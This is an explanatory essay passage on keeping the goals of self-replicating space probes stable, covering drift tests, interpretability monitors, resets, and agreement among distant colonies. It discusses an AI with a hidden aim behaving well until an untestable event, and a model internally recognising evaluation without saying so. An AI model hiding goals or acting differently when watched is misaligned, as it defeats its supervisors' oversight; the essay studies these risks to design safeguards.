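The supervisors would also keep testing the machine as it learns, above all in simulated emergencies. If they are at least as capable as the machine, they should notice any clue that would reveal a test to it. But they cannot simulate a thousand years at a new star in full, and some events are easy to recognise but very hard to produce. A machine with a hidden aim could behave well until such an event occurred. Forethought suggests supervising the machine closely whenever something clearly unprecedented happens, and also inspecting its internal workings.

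### Drift or legitimate learning?

Supervisors need a way to distinguish a machine that has changed its goal from one that has learned something true. They can use each of Forethought's three signs of drift as a test, as the case of the simulated minds illustrates.

The first test compares the machine's new aims with its original instructions. If a probe instructed to "never mine an inhabited object" starts to mine planets that it knows are inhabited, it is obviously contradicting that instruction. But the instruction does not settle whether simulated minds are inhabitants, so a probe could decide either way without plainly contradicting it.

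In the second test, an earlier, less-informed version of the machine judges a short, accurate summary of the new aims. It might readily accept "we now also protect simulated minds", but would probably reject "we now mine computers that run minds, because abandoned ones contained good metal". Forethought proposes having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier version object. The earlier version could also question the later one about its reasoning.

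An earlier version of the machine may object to a change because it lacks information. Suppose a probe has learned that a certain signal is a distress call and now interrupts its mission to answer it. The original, which had not learned what the signal means, would probably see drift if it were told, "We abandon the mission when we hear a certain noise." A fair summary has to include the reasons for a change, but if the machine has drifted, those reasons may contain the faulty argument that caused it.

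The third test checks whether a conclusion depends on something the machine considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it hears the facts. If some originals hear about the simulated minds first and choose to protect them, while others hear about the abandoned machines first and choose to mine the computer, neither answer is reliable. Agreement between the two groups is better evidence, but all the originals may still share a flaw.

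A change that passes all three tests could therefore still be drift, and a legitimate change could fail the second. A failed test is best treated as a reason to stop and investigate. Forethought expects that an institution could usually find the cause of a disagreement and correct the design. If it can't, the institution can fall back on a safe but imperfect option.

### Looking inside the machine

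Inspection could reveal a change of goal before it affects behaviour. In Forethought's proposal, supervisors would monitor selected parts of a machine's internal activity. They could then detect that its goal had changed without reading the argument that changed it, so the argument could not persuade them too. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could make its AI systems highly transparent if it selected them for transparency and devoted the large resources needed to study them.

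Existing tools can detect some information that a model represents internally but leaves out of its output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn another model's internal activity into text and a second to reconstruct the activity from that text. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method showed that the model sometimes represented itself as being evaluated without stating this in its output. A supervisor would want to know this, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. More accurate reconstruction requires more informative text, but the training rewards only the reconstruction directly, not the truth of the text.

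*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a more modest aim than Forethought's. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the internal workings of AI models, but now prioritizes safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve and test monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because reading its outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

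Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has also moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

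Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He worked on the study of a small part of a neural network that Forethought cites as a sign of progress. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggests that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

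Even if Cammarata is right, we could know what each neuron responds to and still not know what the billions of connections between them will do at an unfamiliar star. The limits of today's tools do not refute Forethought's hope, which is about what a determined institution could eventually build. But a builder who launched a probe now could not rely on inspection to detect drift.

Unlike today's researchers, a probe's builders could study a single design for centuries before launch. Learning could reduce that advantage by changing the machine's internal activity until the tools for reading it gave wrong results. Frequent resets would help here too, because they would keep the machine close to the state the builders studied.

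### Minds that might be conscious

Forethought warns that resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. If they are, an institution that repeatedly created, tested and erased them could be a moral catastrophe.

If each of 282 billion probes started 21 originals to judge one case and then erased them, the probes would create and end about 6 trillion minds. The problem would be clearest with emulations of humans, since they might well have the same feelings as the people they came from.

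Forethought leaves open which AI systems could suffer. It suggests that minds very different from ours might not be harmed by the same things, and that builders might be able to design minds that these procedures would not harm. It discusses the methods because unscrupulous people might use them whether or not they are ethical. Builders who want to avoid such harm would have a strong reason to prefer simpler safeguards where they work, such as a fixed controller that has no mind.

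### The cost of never changing

The most extreme safeguard is to halt philosophy, or even all technological and social change. Forethought points out that even an incoherent set of values could last if nobody examined it.

Forethought also notes that an institution that stopped technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. A probe cannot avoid new situations, and banning only philosophy would not help much, because discoveries raise philosophical questions. For example, once a probe's instruments can detect simulated minds, it has to treat them as either inhabitants or metal. If it refuses to think about the question, it will keep following its old rule.

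A policy that never changes also preserves the builders' mistakes. Suppose their rule leads probes to destroy a computer full of minds at one star in 10,000. Across 100 billion stars, machines that followed the rule perfectly would do this 10 million times. Machines that could learn from the first case might avoid most of the others.

Formation Research treats the exact preservation of goals as a danger because a digital ruler could stay the same indefinitely, whereas even North Korea's regime changes somewhat when a new leader takes over. Its proposed remedies include adding random errors to such a system, limiting its lifetime, and restarting it regularly so that others have a chance to end its control. Forethought, by contrast, would use restarts to preserve a goal. Restarts can have both effects, because they restore the original goal but can also leave the machine less able to pursue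 it.

Today's AI systems present the same dilemma. Menon and colleagues point out that agents struggle to pursue a goal steadily over long tasks, which currently limits the risk of deception. A machine that starts with a harmful hidden goal is more dangerous the longer it can keep that goal.

Forethought suggests that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A probe's builders could similarly let a unanimous group of originals amend the policy. To limit the damage from a bad argument, the builders might allow amendments that protect more things but not fewer. The group could then extend protection to the simulated minds but could not later remove it.

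Such a rule would slowly restrict the mission. If a lineage adopted one new protection every 100 stars, and each ruled out 1% of the remaining asteroids, only 13% would still be available after 20,000 stops. To lift a mistaken protection, the originals would also need the power to remove protections, and a false argument could then lead them to remove a sound one.

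## Keeping distant copies in agreement

When a group of originals amends the policy at one star, machines elsewhere keep following the old version until the change reaches them. Machines with identical descriptions can also diverge without any amendment, because they encounter different evidence and make different choices about it. Machines on one planet could settle such differences quickly. In *Chasing the Speed of Light*, Berger, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) got computers on several continents to agree on the order of transactions in less than 0.4 seconds.

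Even the distance between Earth and Mars makes it much harder to keep copies in agreement. A signal takes 3 to 22 minutes each way, and *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping* (2025) concludes that the two planets could not practically share the synchronised process that confirms Bitcoin transactions. Each planet could still handle payments locally and settle accounts with the other later. Colonies of replicators would have to work in a similar way, with much longer delays.

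| Distance | Time for a question and its answer |
|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 6 to 44 minutes |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years |
| Across the galaxy | 200,000 years |
| To the Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years |

### Two colonies 1,000 light years apart

Suppose colonies A and B descend from the same probe and have identical descriptions. In year 0, A finds a computer that runs simulated minds and asks B whether the computer counts as inhabited. The answer arrives in year 2000. Barlow's probes spend only 1,000 years at each star, so they would have left by then.

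A therefore has to decide alone whether to mine the computer. Waiting does little harm if A has other sources of metal, but otherwise A can't build offspring for 2,000 years. A also has to choose which rule to give any offspring it launches before the answer comes. B has to decide whether A's account of the case is complete, because getting an answer to a follow-up question would take another 2,000 years.

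Colonies can fail to agree even when both are willing to compromise. Suppose that in year 0 colony A decides to protect such computers and colony B decides to mine them, and that each colony's announcement reaches the other in year 1000. If each defers to the other, A starts mining and B starts protecting, so they still disagree. In year 2000 they hear of each other's change and switch back.

A rule set before launch could prevent this, such as "if two colonies disagree, both follow the more protective decision". Starting in year 1000, both would protect the computers, but B would already have been mining them for 1,000 years.

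### Colonies that lose contact forever

Colonies within one galaxy can always exchange messages, however slowly, but the expansion of space eventually makes this impossible between distant galaxies. A light signal that leaves the Milky Way today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.6 billion light years away.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance as a budget. A probe's flight and every later message each use up the distance that light could have covered in the same time. If a colony lies at distance R, the probes spread at a fraction v of the speed of light, and the colony and its home galaxy then exchange n messages in turn, the limit is

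R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years

Distances here are today's distances and exclude later expansion. The share of the final colonised volume that can exchange at least n messages with home is 1/(1 + vn)³. The table gives this share for one message home and for a question and its answer. The last three rows use the probe speeds that Armstrong and Sandberg consider.

| Speed of expansion | Can send a message home | Can also receive an answer |
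|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 99% | 13% | 4% |

Faster probes reach more galaxies, but colonies in a larger share of those galaxies can never report back. The home civilization could still send instructions after the probes for a time, but it would never learn whether the most distant colonies followed them.

Nearer colonies have more time to communicate before the expansion of the universe cuts them off. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 messages with the nearest large galaxy outside its own group, 6 million light years away, but only about 70 with the Perseus-Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together, so expansion never cuts them off from one another.

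Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that every such group will be isolated in about 150 billion years. Until then, a civilisation has to keep its outposts' goals in harmony, and a war or an ideology can spread between them. Afterwards, a disaster in one group can't reach the others, but nobody outside can correct a group whose goals have drifted. Ord cautions that these limits assume the expansion of space will keep accelerating, which is not settled.

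Even if colonies lose contact with home and their goals drift, the expansion can continue if each colony finds its own reasons to settle the next galaxy. Olson notes, however, that a civilisation interested only in its home galaxy would gain nothing from colonies that can never signal home.

### One interpreter or many

For a complex goal, Forethought favours having a central institution interpret it, as far as the speed of light allows. The institution can spend a lot of resources on getting each interpretation right. When a question has no clear answer, its ruling also gives everyone the same answer to follow. Machines that each hold their own version of the values might develop small differences and come into conflict over them.

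Distance limits this arrangement. If a probe needs an answer within a 1,000-year stay, the interpreter can be at most 500 light years away. At Ellery's density of stars, one interpreter could serve about 2 million stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would therefore need about 50,000 interpreters, which could also disagree with one another.

Alternatively, every colony could carry a full copy of the interpreter. Identical copies give the same ruling on the same input, so colonies could agree without exchanging messages. They would have to describe each case in a standard form, such as "cold object, 6 kilometres across, contains a working computer". But a standard form can omit the most important fact, such as a reply from the minds inside. If each colony adds whatever seems important, the inputs will differ and the rulings may too.

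A combination seems better than either extreme. The local copy would decide urgent cases and send its evidence to the regional interpreter, whose ruling would apply to later cases.

### Agreement when some colonies are faulty

A faulty colony could send different reports to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows when the non-faulty members of a group can still agree. Agreement here means that all non-faulty members follow the same order and that, if the sender is not faulty, they follow the order it sent.

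Three members cannot meet these conditions if one may be faulty. Suppose colony C sends an order to A and B, and A and B then compare what they received:

- If C is sound, it sends "spare" to both. A faulty B could tell A that the order was "mine". A must still spare the object, because C is sound.
- If C is faulty, it could send "spare" to A and "mine" to B. B then truthfully tells A that it received "mine".

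A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must spare the object in both. By the same reasoning, B must obey the "mine" it received directly from C. So when C is faulty, the two sound colonies act differently.

Adding a fourth colony, D, solves the problem. A, B and D tell one another what C sent, and each follows the majority, or a default if there is no majority. If D is faulty, A and B each have two correct reports and one that may be false. If C is faulty, A, B and D still have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

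In general, tolerating f faulty members takes at least 3f + 1 members. If 3f were enough, three colonies could each simulate f members and so tolerate one faulty colony, which is impossible.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. A and B can then show each other the signed orders they received. If C signed both "mine" and "spare", they know C is faulty and can both follow a default, such as "spare". This works with any number of faulty members.

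With or without signatures, guaranteeing agreement despite f faulty colonies can take f + 1 rounds of messages. For colonies up to 1,000 light years apart, tolerating one faulty colony can take 2,000 years, and tolerating ten can take 11,000. Without signatures, tolerating ten would require 31 colonies and, in the basic version of the method, about 2 quadrillion messages.

### Which assumptions survive the distance

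The method without signatures assumes that messages arrive intact and that the receiver knows who sent them and can detect a missing one. Error-correcting codes can handle noise in transit, but a message relayed through other colonies still depends on them to forward it. *OrbitBFT* (2026), which designs agreement methods for satellite networks, warns that a single faulty satellite on an important path can disrupt agreement by refusing to forward messages. With signatures, a colony can verify a message whatever route it took, and agreement is possible as long as a chain of sound colonies connects all the sound members.

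To detect a missing message, the receiver needs to know the longest it could take to arrive and have a clock that roughly matches the sender's. The travel time between two stars is predictable, and a clock that drifts by one part in a trillion is off by only 0.03 seconds after 1,000 years. It is much harder to set an upper limit on how long a colony will take to reply, since one that is rebuilding after a collision might be silent for centuries.

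Signatures depend on secret keys. A parent that copies its whole memory into its offspring also copies its key, and then either machine can sign as the other. Each colony therefore needs its own key. The signature scheme also has to resist attack for as long as the colonies rely on it.

The hardest assumption for replicators to satisfy is that only a limited number of members are faulty. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (2020) notes that many systems need resource-intensive defences against Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. A faulty replicator can instead build real additional voters. The builders could give votes only to a fixed list of colonies, but a design fault that all of them share would still defeat the vote.

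### Correcting a fault after launch

Suppose a colony discovers after 10,000 years that every probe's software counts two touching rocks as one asteroid. It could send out a correction, but any route that can carry a correction to every probe can also carry a harmful change. A machine that rejects every description that doesn't match the builders' digest will also reject a corrected one. To allow updates, the builders have to let an approved message replace the digest, and anyone who can produce such a message can replace the policy.

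The table compares three rules using hypothetical numbers. Each colony asked to approve a change has an 80% chance of being able to respond and a 1% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful change. The last column adds a shared flaw that misleads every colony in 0.1% of cases.

| Rule | A needed correction gets through | A harmful change gets through | The same, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
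| No updates | never | never | never |
| One colony's signature | 80% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Approval by five of seven colonies | 85% | 2 in a billion | 0.1% |

Refusing all updates is safest if the original design is sound, but it leaves any fault in place at every star. Accepting any update with a single valid signature is quick, but someone who stole the signing key could change every machine their signal reaches. Forethought raises a similar worry about institutions on Earth, where some cyberattacks might cause worldwide problems only if power were centralised.

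Requiring five of seven colonies to approve an update is much safer against separate mistakes. Any two groups of five share at least three colonies, so if no more than two colonies are faulty, at least one shared colony is sound. If sound colonies never approve conflicting updates, two conflicting updates cannot both pass. Updates must not be able to change the approval rule, or one bad update could abolish it.

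A warning can't overtake a harmful update, because both travel at the speed of light. If the sender discovers the harm 500 years after sending the update, the warning will reach each colony 500 years after the update does. Colonies that wait 1,000 years before installing the update would receive the warning in time. A few colonies could try the update on separate copies of their machines, then install it early as a test. The builders could also have a tenth of the colonies refuse all updates, so no single message could change the whole population.

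### Can rules fixed in advance settle differences?

Forethought argues that colonies too far apart to communicate could still remain faithful to their original goal. If each expedition has stable values, each colony can follow the goal by itself. Colonies that meet later may have developed different ways of pursuing it, but perfectly preserved rules from before the launch could determine how to settle their differences.

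Research on computer networks helps identify which rules could work without consultation. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains a theorem that programs can reach consistent results without coordination only if new information never overturns their earlier conclusions. Deleting a stored object once nothing refers to it, for example, requires coordination, because a computer has to hear from every other computer in the network to be sure that no references remain.

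Colonies can follow the rule "protect whatever any colony has found to be inhabited" without coordinating. Each colony keeps a list of inhabited places, adds every discovery it hears about and never removes one. The lists may differ for thousands of years, but they become the same once all the messages arrive. By contrast, a colony following the rule "mine anything that no colony has found to be inhabited" would have to hear from all the others before mining anything.

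*On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Setups* (2021) finds that with some of these data types, the working participants' copies will come to match however many other participants are faulty, as long as the working ones stay connected and can verify who sent each message. But they may agree on something false. If the colonies share a list of asteroids not to mine, one faulty colony could add every asteroid to it, and all the others would stop mining.

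Some rules can be broken by a combination of actions that are harmless separately. Suppose the policy requires machines to leave at least one asteroid at every star. If two remain and two groups of machines each mine a different one without consulting the other, each group has followed the rule as far as it can tell, but no asteroid is left. The method in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency* avoids coordination only for rules that separate actions can never combine to break.

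Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, shows that irrevocable choices between incompatible outcomes, such as electing one of two leaders, require coordination. Builders can do some of this coordination before launch, for instance by assigning every star between two colonies to the colony with the lower serial number, but they can't do it for disputes they don't foresee.

The main objection to Forethought's claim is that a drifted colony might reinterpret the rules or ignore them. If each of 1,000 colonies independently has a 99.9% chance of staying faithful, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. Colonies that ignore burdensome rules may also spread faster, like Hanson's competing colonists. Comparing digests when two colonies meet would not reveal drift in their learned values.

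Rules fixed in advance are therefore most useful between colonies that still share a goal but disagree about how to pursue it. They cannot return a colony to a goal it has abandoned, so Forethought's claim depends on how stable each colony is on its own.

### Hostile outsiders

Error correction is designed for random damage. An intruder who rewrites a probe's description can also compute new check symbols, so the altered version will pass the check. The builders' digest would expose the change unless the intruder replaced that too. An outsider who captured one probe could also study it for weaknesses that every other probe shares. Giving each colony its own key would limit the damage, since a captured colony could cast only its own vote.

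Outsiders could also destroy the machines or claim stars before the machines reach them. Forethought treats alien civilisations as the main exception to its case for stability, because they might already be more powerful at first contact. If defence is easier than attack, each side could keep the territory it holds; otherwise, Forethought considers the outcome hard to predict.

Even without a war, another civilisation would limit how far the machines could spread. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilisation means that one's own expansion will eventually stop at a boundary with it. Forethought expects billions of years to pass before humanity first sees another civilisation, even assuming that aliens are fairly common. The threat would end when groups of galaxies become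 isolated, but only for a group that a single institution already controlled.
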